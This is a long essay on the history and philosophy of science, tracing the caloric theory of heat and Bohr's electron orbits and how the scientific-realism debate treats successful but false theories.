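dQ = M dV + N dp

where M and N are quantities for experiment to determine. If the air warms by dT at constant pressure, its volume grows by (V/T)dT, so the heat needed per degree is C_p = MV/T. If it warms at constant volume, the pressure grows by (p/T)dT, and the heat needed per degree is C_v = Np/T. In a sound wave dQ is zero, and therefore

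dp/dV = −M/N = −(C_p/C_v) × (p/V)

Boyle's law gives −p/V. Air in a sound wave is therefore stiffer than Newton assumed by the factor C_p/C_v, which is 1.40 for air, and the speed rises by the square root of that factor:

v = 280 × √1.40 = 331 m/s

This calculation does not depend on what heat is. It assumes only that some amount of heat enters or leaves the gas during each small change, not that the gas contains a definite amount of heat.

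### Which steps mention caloric

Laplace did not argue in this way in 1816, when he first published the formula with the ratio of specific heats. His short paper, *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, contains six steps:

| Step | Mentions caloric? | Later fate |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's formula gives the speed if the temperature stays constant | No | Kept |
| Compression warms air | No | Kept |
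| Heat spreads too slowly to escape during one vibration | No, only "heat" | Kept |
| When air warms at constant pressure, some caloric becomes latent and expands it, and compression releases this caloric again | Yes | Abandoned |
| The true speed is Newton's multiplied by √(C_p/C_v) | No | Kept |
| The heat contained in air at constant pressure is proportional to its volume | Not by name, but it assumes that air contains a definite amount of heat | Abandoned |

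Laplace needed the last step to get a number, because nobody had yet published a measurement of C_p/C_v. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had found that air at 1.36 atmospheres gave off 1.24 times as much heat on cooling as an equal volume of air at one atmosphere. From this result and his assumption about heat content, Laplace calculated the ratio as 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. This gave a speed of sound of about 345 metres per second at 6 °C, where French academicians had measured 337. He concluded that the agreement "unarguably establishes" that latent heat released by compression accounted for Newton's error.

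The step that relied on a definite heat content agreed with experiment only because of a faulty measurement by Delaroche and Bérard. Finn points out that the denser air should have given off 1.36 times as much heat. With that figure, Laplace's method gives 0.36/0.36, or exactly 1, and so no correction to Newton.

Laplace then changed his theory of heat twice without changing his explanation of sound. In 1821 he made the pressure proportional to the square of the caloric round each molecule. This made the calculated speed of sound too high, so he supposed that some heat escaped during each vibration after all. In 1822 he decided that the excess heat became latent instead, and his formula then gave a speed about 6 per cent too high.

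Laplace calculated his final value for the speed of sound in 1823, using a direct measurement of C_p/C_v. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter had apparently repeated an experiment by Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes, who pumped a little air out of a glass vessel, opened a valve just long enough for the pressure to equalize, and closed it again. The air rushing in compressed and warmed the air inside. As the vessel cooled, the pressure dropped slightly. If the pressure started 14 millimetres of mercury below atmospheric and ended 4 millimetres below, the quick compression raised it by 14 millimetres, but the same compression at constant temperature would have raised it by only 10. C_p/C_v is the ratio of the two, 1.4. Gay-Lussac and Welter obtained 1.3748, from which Laplace calculated a speed of 337.7 metres per second, within 1 per cent of the latest measurement, 340.9. Finn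 describes this calculation as essentially independent of any theory of heat.

Laplace still believed in caloric and used the new ratio to support it. His theory implied that air at 1.36 atmospheres should give off about 1.25 times as much heat as the same volume at one atmosphere, and he considered Delaroche and Bérard's measurement of 1.24 a good confirmation. The correct figure is 1.36, so his prediction was wrong.

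### Carnot's engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given quantity of heat could do in an engine, which he compared to a waterwheel. *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* explains that the power of a waterfall depends on the quantity of water and the height of its fall, and that Carnot thought the power of heat depended in the same way on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature between the furnace and the condenser. In his view, caloric did work as it passed from the furnace to the condenser, and all of it reached the condenser.

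Carnot concluded that no engine working between two given temperatures can do more work from the same heat than a reversible one, an ideal engine that can run backwards and undo everything it did. The limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air.

Carnot's proof relied heavily on the conservation of heat. Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the furnace and does 25 units of work, while a better engine does the same work with only 80. The better engine could then drive the reversible one backwards. If heat is conserved, as Carnot assumed, the better engine would let 80 units of caloric fall to the condenser and the reversible engine would lift 100 back up. Each round would leave 20 extra units in the furnace without any net work. Those extra units could drive a third engine forever, and since perpetual motion is impossible, the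 better engine cannot exist.

If heat is not conserved, this argument fails. With work measured in the same units as heat, the reversible engine delivers only 75 units to the condenser and the better engine only 55. Running the pair together moves 20 units of heat from the condenser to the furnace and creates no work from nothing. Carnot's theorem is true, but the contradiction in his proof depends on the false premise that heat is conserved.

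The reversible engine itself owes less to caloric. Norton (2022) traces the model for Sadi Carnot's general method to his father Lazare's theory of machines. Sadi also came to doubt that heat was conserved, in notes that his brother published only in 1878.

### Rumford, Joule and Clausius

There was already evidence that friction could produce heat without limit. Count Rumford, who supervised the making of cannon in Munich, reported in 1798 that he had pressed a blunt steel borer against a turning metal cylinder weighing 113 pounds. After half an hour the cylinder was about 70 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, and the borer had scraped off only 837 grains of dust, about 54 grams. If all the heat had come from latent caloric squeezed out of the crushed metal, as calorists could say, the dust, only about a 948th part of the cylinder, would have had to release enough to heat itself by some 66,000 degrees.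 Rumford also found that the chips from boring had the same specific heat as the solid metal, which one would not expect if they had lost caloric. In another trial he boiled a box of water in two and a half hours by friction alone.

Laplace and Carnot did their most important work with caloric up to 25 years after Humphry Davy melted ice by rubbing it in 1799. This makes it hard to believe the standard story that Rumford and Davy destroyed the basis of the caloric theory. Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* repeats that story with a sceptical "we are told". The theory that heat is motion was still undeveloped and, as Votsis and Schurz note, could not yet compete with caloric. Rumford had also not shown that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat.

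In the 1840s James Prescott Joule, an English brewer and physicist, measured how much work it took to produce a given amount of heat. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a tank of water. By 1850 he had found that 772 foot-pounds of work warmed a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, within 1 per cent of the modern figure. Friction in mercury gave 774, and friction between iron plates gave 775. If friction released caloric stored in a material, different materials would be unlikely to release the same amount for the same work.

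Joule also tested the idea that air needs latent heat to expand. In 1845 he let compressed air rush into an empty vessel, with both vessels standing in water, and the water's temperature did not change. Air that expanded against the pressure of the atmosphere did cool the water. On Laplace's account, the expanded air should have absorbed caloric in both cases. Joule's result showed instead that heat disappears when the air does work pushing something back. Later, more sensitive experiments found a slight cooling even without such work, caused by attraction between molecules.

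This gave Laplace's correction a better foundation. Siméon Denis Poisson had calculated from the speed of sound that compressing air by 1/116 of its volume should warm it by one degree Celsius. That compression takes about 675 joules of work for a kilogram of air at 0 °C. Warming the air by one degree takes about 718 joules, so the compression should warm it by 0.94 degrees. Joule made a similar calculation in 1847 and declared that it fully confirmed Laplace.

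In 1850 Rudolf Clausius showed that Carnot's theorem still held without the assumption that all the heat reaches the condenser. An engine uses up heat in proportion to the work it does, and the rest passes on to the condenser. Clausius replaced Carnot's appeal to perpetual motion with the principle that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. The pair of engines in the example would violate this principle by moving 20 units of heat from the colder body to the hotter one, so the better engine is still impossible. Clausius also derived that the specific heat of an ideal gas does not depend on its density, contrary to what Carnot and Laplace had thought, and Regnault's measurements of real gases soon supported him.

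### Why nobody could correct the fluid

Part of the caloric theory does have a correction parameter. If J is the amount of work equivalent to one unit of heat, an engine that takes in heat Q and does work W delivers

Q − W/J

to the condenser. Carnot's assumption amounts to leaving out W/J. The error was small in practice, because steam engines of his time turned only a few per cent of their heat into work. When hot and cold water mix, almost no work is done and heat is conserved almost exactly. "Heat is conserved" is therefore a good approximation under known conditions, like Boyle's law for a thin gas.

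The fluid also had adjustable quantities: its weight, the strength of its self-repulsion, and the share of it that was latent. Adjusting them does not turn the caloric theory into a theory of molecular motion. A weightless fluid is still a fluid, and if its self-repulsion is reduced to zero, the gas exerts no pressure, whereas Bernoulli's moving molecules exert pressure without repelling one another. The kinetic theory depends on the speed of the molecules, which does not appear in the calorists' explanation of pressure. Whewell saw the difficulty and quoted André-Marie Ampère's remark that attributing a repulsive force to heat is contradictory if heat consists of vibrations. Physicists could keep the measurements and several equations, but they had to find another cause of pressure and expansion.

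### What survived

Philosophers have argued about caloric since Larry Laudan used it in 1981 as an example of a successful theory that turned out to be false. The most detailed reply is by Stathis Psillos, who argued in *Scientific Realism* (1999) that the theory's successes did not depend on the idea that heat is a fluid. But Hasok Chang argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002) that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to those successes.

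Psillos is right that the 1823 calculation of the speed of sound did not need caloric. That same year, Poisson calculated the speed from Clément and Desormes's measurements without committing himself to any theory of heat. Physicists did not give up caloric for another quarter of a century, so it did not take hindsight to see that the calculation could be done without it.

Chang's case is stronger elsewhere. Carnot's original proof needed heat to be conserved, though not to be a fluid. The explanations of thermal expansion and gas pressure needed the fluid to repel itself, an idea that no longer has any place in physics. Votsis and Schurz answer that even here something carried over, but only relations, not the things related. In both theories, more heat produces more outward push, which produces a larger volume. This relation is rather loose, however, and it does not always hold, since water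 between 0 and 4 °C contracts when heated.

Scholars disagree about whether the calorists themselves were committed to the fluid. Psillos maintains that they were not, citing Black's caution about all theories of heat and Lavoisier and Laplace's statement in 1783 that their measurements did not depend on what heat is. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, quotes Lavoisier's claim that one can hardly think about thermal phenomena without admitting a special fluid. Stanford later argues that Black distrusted theorizing in general, yet called a fluid account the most probable he knew, and that the 1783 paper explains particular phenomena by material heat. Morris, in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*, likewise argues that the concept of heat was integral to Lavoisier's chemistry. Lavoisier thought that oxygen gas contained caloric and released it during combustion.

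Some historians and philosophers doubt that historical evidence can settle such disputes, because each side selects and interprets it according to its own philosophy. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, replies that ordinary standards of historical adequacy can decide between the two readings of Black and Lavoisier. He favours Stanford's, and the texts support that reading of Lavoisier, although Lavoisier did concede that the fluid was a hypothesis. Laplace's 1816 paper also supports Stanford's reading, since Laplace took his result to establish the role of latent heat. But these texts can show only what the calorists believed. Whether a calculation needs caloric depends on its premises, and Laplace was wrong about whether his did.

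Myrvold (2019), in a paper whose title begins *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suggests that philosophers have been misled by an accident of language. Physicists might have kept the word "caloric" and changed its meaning, and he asks what we would then say about the theory. The engine in the example shows that this is a serious possibility. Suppose its furnace is at 400 kelvin and its condenser at 300, and it takes in 100 units of heat and gives out 75. Heat is not conserved, but heat divided by temperature is 0.25 at both the furnace (100/400) and the condenser (75/300). Clausius later named this quantity entropy. Multiplying it by the 100-degree fall in temperature gives 25, the work done, as in Carnot's waterfall.

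Black's experiments require a different quantity. When a kilogram of water at 360 kelvin mixes with a kilogram at 280, the total energy stays the same, but the entropy rises by about 66 joules per kelvin. Lunn's *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle* distinguishes two kinds of conservation, named after Black and Carnot, which hold under different conditions and lead to energy and entropy respectively. Myrvold's question does bring out a continuity that the disappearance of the word "caloric" hides. But to keep the word, physicists would have had to use it for both quantities or choose one, and neither consists of particles that repel one another.

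## The Bohr orbit, 1913–1926, and its later uses

Physicists believed in Bohr's electron orbits for about a dozen years. Some values calculated from the theory agreed with measurement to five figures, closer than anything the caloric theory achieved. But physicists gave up the orbits because no refinement made them work for atoms with more than one electron. Some physicists now use classical orbits again to explain the spectra of very large atoms, although they don't think the electrons follow them.

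### Bohr's assumptions and the hydrogen spectrum

By 1911 Ernest Rutherford had concluded from scattering experiments that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. According to the electrodynamics of the time, an orbiting electron gives off light continuously, loses energy and spirals inwards. In hydrogen it would reach the nucleus in about 16 trillionths of a second. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, ruled this out by assumption. An atom has certain "stationary" states in which the electron circles the nucleus without radiating. Ordinary mechanics describes the motion within such a state but not the passage from one state to another. During that passage the atom emits light of a single frequency ν, and Planck's constant h fixes the frequency:

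hν = energy of the first state − energy of the second

Many physicists found the radiationless states and sudden jumps hard to accept, according to Kragh (2011), and critics such as J. J. Thomson and Johannes Stark attacked the theory on those grounds.

Bohr made three further assumptions to keep the calculation simple. He took the nucleus to be so heavy that it stays at rest, the electron to be slow compared with light, and the orbit to be a circle, while noting that for a single electron the last of these changed nothing. To find the energies, let m be the electron's mass, v its speed and r the radius of the orbit, and measure charge in units that make the attraction between electron and nucleus e²/r². This attraction holds the electron in its circle, and its angular momentum must be a whole number n of units of h/2π:

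mv²/r = e²/r²  and  mvr = nh/2π

Solving for r, and then adding the kinetic energy e²/2r to the electrical energy −e²/r, gives

r = n²h²/(4π²me²)  and  E = −2π²me⁴/(h²n²)

For n = 1 the radius is 0.053 nanometres and the energy is −13.6 electronvolts, where an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The other energies are −13.6/n². The frequency emitted in a jump from state a to state b is

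ν = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/b² − 1/a²)

With b = 2 and a = 3, 4, 5 and so on, this is the Balmer series, the visible lines of hydrogen. A jump from 3 to 2 gives red light at 656 nanometres.

Spectroscopists already knew the pattern of whole numbers and had measured the factor in front, the Rydberg constant, as 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated it from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant. His values gave 3.10 × 10¹⁵, nearly 6 per cent too low. He said the measured constants were uncertain enough to account for the gap, and he was right. His figure for the electron's charge, e, was 2 per cent too small, and the result varies as the fifth power of e because he took the mass from the measured ratio e/m. Ernan McMullin, whom Luo and Chua quote, described the fit as good to three figures, which is true with modern constants but not with those Bohr used in July 1913.

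### Corrections that worked

Three of Bohr's assumptions set to zero a quantity that physicists could put back. The others could not be corrected this way, because putting radiation back into the orbit made the model atom collapse, and the assumption of a definite path had no quantity to adjust.

| Assumption in 1913 | Quantity set to zero | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The nucleus stays at rest | Electron mass divided by nuclear mass, 1/1836 in hydrogen | Bohr corrected it in 1913 |
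| The electron moves slowly | Its speed divided by that of light, 1/137 for n = 1 | Sommerfeld corrected it in 1916 |
| The path is a circle | The eccentricity of an ellipse | Bohr and others relaxed it in 1914–16 |
| The electron does not radiate on its path | The power radiated | Restoring it destroys the atom |
| The electron follows a definite path | None | Physicists dropped it in 1924–25 |

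The first correction to Bohr's model was for the motion of the nucleus. Astronomers had found an unexplained series of lines in the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis, and the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler had produced some of the same lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Most people attributed the lines to hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium atoms with one electron missing. Because the helium nucleus has twice hydrogen's charge, the Rydberg constant for these atoms should have been exactly four times hydrogen's. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a historical article from the American Institute of Physics, recounts Fowler's objection that the measured ratio was 4.0016.

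Bohr answered that the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. If M is the mass of the nucleus, this replaces m in the energy formula by mM/(m + M), and the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + m/M_H)/(1 + m/M_He) = 4 × 1.000545/1.000137 = 4.00163

The correction had no adjustable constant, because physicists already knew the masses from other experiments. Fowler accepted it. Bohr (1915), in *On the Quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, added that Evan Evans had since obtained the lines in helium so pure that it showed no hydrogen lines.

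Fowler then worked backwards from his spectra and found that the hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, give or take 12. The modern figure is 1,836.15. Bohr also realized that heavier forms of hydrogen would have slightly shifted lines (Kragh, 2013, *The many faces of the Bohr atom*). He looked for one in the laboratory without success. Harold Urey and two colleagues used the same idea in 1932 to discover deuterium, whose red line lies 0.18 nanometres from that of ordinary hydrogen. The finite mass of the nucleus, like van der Waals's attraction between molecules, had been restored to repair a small error and also accounted for something new.

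Physicists moved away from the circular orbit after Stark discovered that a strong electric field splits the hydrogen lines. Bohr calculated the distance between the two outer components by assuming that they came from the most extreme elliptical orbits, which are straight lines through the nucleus along the field. Stark measured distances only 0.79 to 0.90 times as large, and Bohr suggested that Stark had slightly overestimated his fields. But the error was in Bohr's calculation. In 1916 Paul Epstein and Karl Schwarzschild worked out the electron's motion in the field completely, and their result has n(n − 1) where Bohr's has n². For the first five Balmer lines, this reduces Bohr's distances to 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.89 of their size, which fits Stark's measurements well.

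Arnold Sommerfeld's treatment of fast electrons, published in 1916, was the most impressive correction. He described each ellipse by two whole numbers, n for its size and k for its angular momentum, with k running from 1 to n. Without relativity all ellipses with the same n have the same energy. But an electron on a narrow ellipse moves very fast as it passes the nucleus, and relativity lowers its energy more than that of an electron on a circle. To a good approximation, the energies are

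E = −(13.6/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

where α is 2πe²/hc, about 1/137, and c is the speed of light. For n = 2, the last bracket is 1/4 for the circle (k = 2) and 5/4 for the ellipse (k = 1). The two energies therefore differ by 13.6α²/16, or 0.000045 electronvolts, which corresponds to a frequency of 10.95 gigahertz. The modern measurement is 10.97. In the red line of hydrogen, this gap separates two components by only about 0.016 nanometres. In ionized helium such gaps are sixteen times larger, and Friedrich Paschen measured them there. His assistant Walther Gerlach later recalled Paschen announcing that, as of that day, the theory of relativity existed.

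### Helium and other failures

The ionized helium atom has one electron and fits Bohr's theory almost perfectly. The neutral atom has two, and Bohr placed them at opposite ends of a diameter of the same circle. The nucleus pulls each electron with a force 2e²/r², and the other electron, at a distance of 2r, pushes it away with e²/4r². The net force is 1.75e²/r², so each electron moves as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge 1.75. The energy needed to remove both is

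2 × 13.6 × 1.75² = 83.3 electronvolts

Removing the electron from the ion takes 4 × 13.6, or 54.4, which leaves 28.9 for the first electron.

In 1915 Bohr gave the energy needed to ionize helium as 29.3 volts, whereas James Franck and Gustav Hertz had measured 20.5. He suggested that they had only lifted an electron in the helium to a higher state, and that the helium then gave off light that ionized impurities or knocked electrons out of the metal parts of the apparatus. This was a good guess, since helium's lowest excited state is 19.8 electronvolts above its ground state and ionization takes 24.6. But Bohr's own value was 4.7 electronvolts too high.

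Around 1920 Bohr and his assistant Hendrik Kramers concluded instead that helium's two electrons move on separate circles that cross at an angle. Kramers and the American physicist John Van Vleck calculated the energy of this arrangement in 1922 and 1923, and found that removing one electron should take a little under 21 electronvolts, which is nearly 4 electronvolts too low. Each correction to the hydrogen model had reduced the error, but this much more elaborate model of helium only replaced an overestimate with an underestimate almost as large.

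*An examination of the quantum theories III*, a 1934 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, lists other failures of Bohr's theory: the hydrogen molecule, its ion, the normal and excited states of helium, the anomalous Zeeman effect and the Ramsauer effect. In Bohr's hydrogen molecule, two electrons circle the line between the nuclei, which gives a binding energy of 2.7 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 4.5. In the Ramsauer effect, slow electrons pass through some gases with almost no scattering, which makes sense for waves but not for particles on paths. *Critique of Bohr Theory and of the Old Quantum Mechanics*, a university course text, describes the theory's failures as mainly omissions. That is true of the brightness of spectral lines, which the theory could not calculate properly, but for helium and the hydrogen molecule it gave definite but wrong values.

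The Zeeman effect is the splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field. An orbiting electron acts as a small magnet, and the theory implied that each line should split into three. Many lines do not. Sodium's two yellow lines, for example, split into four and six. In the early 1920s Alfred Landé found rules that reproduced these patterns, but they required half-integer quantum numbers, and the orbit model could not explain why angular momentum should come in halves. In late 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the electron itself has an angular momentum of half a unit, called spin. Landé's half-integers had reflected this real property, which the orbit model left out.

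From 1921 Bohr used orbits to account for the whole periodic table, describing atoms as interlocking ellipses, some of which passed inside the orbits of the inner electrons. Many physicists assumed that he had unpublished calculations behind these pictures. Kramers later recalled that there were none and that Bohr had combined spectroscopic and chemical evidence by intuition. In December 1924 Wolfgang Pauli, whose exclusion principle soon replaced Bohr's account, told Bohr that he had avoided the word "orbit" altogether. Pauli thought that the energies and angular momenta of the states were "something much more real than the 'orbits'".

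Bohr had already begun to doubt the pictures. As Kragh reports, he wrote in 1922 that one was working with analogies, and his 1924 theory with Kramers and John Slater contained no orbiting electrons. Physicists thus abandoned the electron's path before Werner Heisenberg produced a working replacement in 1925. But Kragh (2013) argues in *Niels Bohr's theory of atoms and molecules* that historians have exaggerated the sense of crisis, and that physicists took some anomalies very seriously and more or less ignored others, not always for good reasons.

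### How wrong orbits gave right numbers

Quantum mechanics gives the same hydrogen energies as Bohr's theory, −13.6/n² electronvolts. In 1926 Pauli derived them from Heisenberg's theory, and Erwin Schrödinger derived them from his wave equation. But in quantum mechanics the electron in the lowest state has no path. The theory gives only the probability of finding it at each place, which depends only on the distance from the nucleus. The most probable distance is Bohr's radius, and the average distance is 1.5 times that. The electron's orbital angular momentum is zero, whereas Bohr's theory gave it one unit of h/2π. Sommerfeld had excluded zero because such an orbit would be a straight line through the nucleus. The lowest state does not radiate because its charge distribution never changes. The higher states do radiate, typically after about a hundred-millionth of a second, so they are only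 approximately stationary.

Bohr's own paper contains most of the explanation for the match. He showed that the Rydberg constant follows from much weaker assumptions than the ones he began with. Suppose that the energies have the form −hK/n², as the spectrum suggests, where K is an unknown constant, and that each jump releases one quantum. For large n, a jump from n to n − 1 then emits light at a frequency close to 2K/n³. In ordinary mechanics, an electron that needs an energy W to escape circles the nucleus at the frequency

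ω = √(2W³/m)/(πe²)

Ordinary electrodynamics works well for very large orbits, and it makes the frequency of the light equal to that of the revolution. Putting W = hK/n² and setting the two frequencies equal gives

K = 2π²me⁴/h³

which is Bohr's formula again. This argument needs a definite path only when n is large, and quantum mechanics also allows an electron in that range to go round the nucleus much as a particle would, at least for a while.

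Radio astronomers have tested this range. A jump from n = 110 to n = 109 should emit at 5.009 gigahertz, between the classical frequencies of revolution in the two states, 4.94 and 5.08, and interstellar hydrogen does emit at that frequency. So the agreement on the Rydberg constant supports the large orbits, as approximations, but gives little evidence about the small ones. Similarly, Laplace could calculate the speed of sound without the part of his theory that was wrong.

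The fine-structure formula is more puzzling, since Sommerfeld did use small orbits, and in 1928 Paul Dirac derived exactly the same energies from relativistic quantum mechanics. The two results agree because Sommerfeld's two errors, assigning the wrong angular momentum and leaving out spin, cancel in the energies. In quantum mechanics without spin, relativity gives his approximate formula with k replaced by l + ½, where l is the orbital angular momentum and can be zero. For n = 2, the gap then becomes 8/3 of Sommerfeld's, or 29 gigahertz, which is far too large. Including spin replaces l + ½ with j + ½, where j is the total angular momentum, orbital plus spin. Since j is always a half-integer, j + ½ is a whole number, like k, and the gap returns to 10.95 gigahertz. Some physicists have looked for a deeper reason for the cancellation in a symmetry that the classical and quantum problems share.

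The errors cancelled in the energies, but the older theory was still wrong about which jumps occur. Bohr had derived a rule that k must change by exactly one in a jump, which Physics Today's *Niels Bohr between physics and chemistry* describes as the basis for his electron structures of the elements. Under this rule the red line of hydrogen has three components. Dirac's theory also permits jumps in which j + ½ stays the same, which brings the number to five. Anyone who compared only the energies would have found no residual and missed this error.

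Something similar happened in 1922, when Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field and it split in two. The Bohr–Sommerfeld theory led physicists to expect two beams, from an electron with one unit of orbital angular momentum. The outer electron of silver actually has none. Its spin is half a unit, but spin produces twice as much magnetism per unit as orbital motion does, so the deflection is the same. AIP calls the experiment an unequivocal ruling for the quantum theory of the time. Kragh counts it, along with the fine structure, among impressive confirmations that "turned out to be spurious". The experiment established that the directions of atomic magnets are quantized, a part of the theory that survived, but it gave no evidence for orbits.

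Helium allows a better comparison of the theories because the old theory's errors did not cancel there. A simple quantum calculation with one adjustable number, the effective charge of the nucleus, gives an ionization energy of 23.1 electronvolts, against a measured 24.6. In 1929 Egil Hylleraas came within about 0.01 electronvolts of the measured value by using a more flexible description that let the electrons avoid each other. Refining the quantum calculation steadily improved the answer for the same atom on which Kramers had failed with the old theory.

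### Orbits that explain without existing

Physicists returned to classical orbits when studying Rydberg atoms, whose outermost electron is only weakly bound. These atoms can be a thousand or more times as wide as ordinary atoms. Physicists describe them with semiclassical methods, which combine classical paths with quantum waves.

In 1969 William Garton and Frank Tomkins measured how barium vapour absorbs ultraviolet light in a strong magnetic field. Near the energy at which the atom loses an electron, the absorption rose and fell at regular energy intervals, about 1.5 times the energy quantum of a free electron circling in the same field. Classical mechanics accounts for this spacing. An electron that leaves the nucleus at right angles to the field returns in two-thirds of the time a free electron takes to complete a circle. In a field of 6 tesla, the return takes about 4 trillionths of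 a second. A wave that follows this path interferes with itself when it returns. The interference strengthens or weakens the absorption depending on the energy, and the pattern repeats at intervals of Planck's constant divided by the return time. Experiments on hydrogen in the 1980s found more patterns of this kind, with return times that matched those of other closed classical paths.

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich argues from such cases that fictions can explain. Hans Vaihinger, who held that science is full of useful fictions, had denied this in 1911. Bokulich (2009), in *Explanatory Fictions*, replies that classical orbits do more than simplify calculation, because physicists can use them to work out how the spectrum would change if the field or the energy were different. Each change alters the paths and their return times. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, also treats the Rydberg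 atom as a clear case of a fictional model that helps explain. Bokulich extends the argument to Bohr's model of hydrogen, which she thinks explains the spectrum even though physicists cannot turn it into quantum mechanics by removing its false assumptions one at a time.

The obvious objection is that electrons do not follow these paths, so the paths cannot cause any feature of a spectrum. Bokulich adapts an account by James Woodward, in which to explain something is to show how it would change if someone intervened on its cause. Nobody can intervene on a path that does not exist, and Bokulich drops the requirement that intervention be possible. Schindler (2014), in *Explanatory fictions*, examines the consequences of dropping it. He also finds a tension between Bokulich's aim of having the fictions explain independently of the theory that replaced them and her requirement that their use be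 justified. He concludes that the account is unworkable as it stands.

Her opponents have a plausible alternative in the semiclassical case. Quantum waves add up along classical paths and largely cancel elsewhere, so a closed path marks where the returning wave is strong. On this account, the wave provides the explanation, and "orbit" is a short name for part of its pattern. Her defenders can answer that an exact quantum calculation reproduces the whole spectrum without showing why the intervals have the size they do, and that physicists learn why by looking at the paths. Both sides can accept all of the physics, but they disagree about whether an explanation may mention things that do not exist.

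The argument is weaker for Bohr's own model. Semiclassical theory gives the conditions under which its paths are reliable, and they work best for large atoms and strong fields. Bohr assigned one path to each state, including the smallest, where the paths are least reliable. Semiclassical physicists do not do this even for helium. In the early 1990s they calculated the total energy of its lowest state to within about 1 per cent by summing contributions from many unstable closed paths, without assuming that the electrons followed any of them.

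## The debate over what separates the two fates, 1981–2026

Laplace believed in caloric and calculated the speed of sound to within 1 per cent, and Sommerfeld believed in electron orbits and calculated the fine structure of hydrogen even more accurately. Both theories were false, so a good prediction doesn't show that a theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy argued in 1893 that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. The modern debate began in 1981, and much of it concerns which parts of a successful theory are likely to last.

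### Success without truth

Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argued against the view that mature scientific theories are roughly true, that their central terms refer to real things, and that each new theory preserves its predecessor as a limiting case. The main argument for this view was Hilary Putnam's claim that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

Laudan replied that a theory's success is often a poor guide to whether the things it describes exist. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists worked so badly that most of them gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for some thirty years. Theories of the ether and of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, succeeded although neither thing exists. Laudan listed about a dozen successful but false theories, including the caloric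 theory, and guessed that there were six of these for every successful theory whose terms refer to real things.

Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction, and they disagree about its form. On one reading, most successful past theories turned out false, so ours probably will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody knows how to count theories, and that the evidence for the humoral theory of medicine, which is on Laudan's list, was never comparable to the evidence for its modern counterparts. Stathis Psillos proposed the other reading, which requires only a few convincing examples rather than a count. If current theories are true, then caloric and the ether do not exist. Yet theories about them succeeded, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled lists of false theories that made more impressive predictions.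 Vickers's list includes Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium and Sommerfeld's prediction of fine structure.

### Surviving equations and working posits

In 1989 John Worrall answered that equations survive even when the things they describe do not. Henri Poincaré had made the same point in 1900, using Augustin-Jean Fresnel's formulas for reflected light. Fresnel worked them out in the 1820s on the assumption that light is a vibration of the ether. When light strikes a transparent material head-on, the reflected wave has

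(n − 1)/(n + 1)

of the amplitude of the incoming one, where n is the material's refractive index. For glass, with n about 1.5, that is one-fifth of the amplitude and so 4 per cent of the energy. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gives the same formula, and opticians still use it. Worrall's structural realism therefore recommends believing what a theory says about relations between quantities, but not what it says about the nature of the things related.

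Equations seldom survive as neatly as Fresnel's did. Dieks, in *Continuity and discontinuity in theory change*, argues that old successes usually return as approximations that hold under limited conditions, derived from a theory with quite different foundations. He takes an extreme example from Aristotle, who held that a body's speed equals the force on it divided by the resistance of the medium, v = F/R. Newton's law with friction included is

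m × (rate of change of v) = F − Rv

and its solution settles down to F/R, exactly as Aristotle said.

This is the equation for Norton's falling body, with k = R/m, so its solution gives Galileo's gt at the start of the fall and Aristotle's constant speed at the end. With k at 10 per second, as for a small bead in thick oil, the bead comes within 1 per cent of its final speed in less than half a second. Newton's theory recovers both laws as limiting cases, so being recoverable in this way does not explain why physicists kept Galileo's account of fall and rejected Aristotle's account of motion. The difference is that in Newton's theory gravity produces the same acceleration however large k is, and resistance is a separate force. Force determines speed, as Aristotle thought, only when resistance cancels that acceleration.

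Philip Kitcher proposed in 1993 that a theory's posits are of two kinds. Working posits appear in the theory's successful explanations, whereas presuppositional posits merely seem to have to exist if those explanations are true. Psillos similarly separated the claims that produced a theory's successes from those that played no part in them. This is selective realism, the view that only the parts of a theory that produced its success deserve belief.

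To apply it, we need a test for whether a claim contributed to a prediction. Psillos counts a claim as essential to a prediction if the rest of the theory cannot give the prediction without it and no reasonable alternative can replace it. Lyons objected that whether a claim has alternatives has no bearing on whether scientists actually used it. Vickers then suggested a narrower rule, which Mario Alai also defends. Under this rule, we should not believe a claim if a weaker one that follows from it would give the same prediction. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound needed only the weaker claim that heat does not escape during a vibration. Bohr's ratio of 4.00163 for ionized helium needed only the claim that energies are proportional to mM/(m + M), and quantum mechanics gives the same proportionality without orbits.

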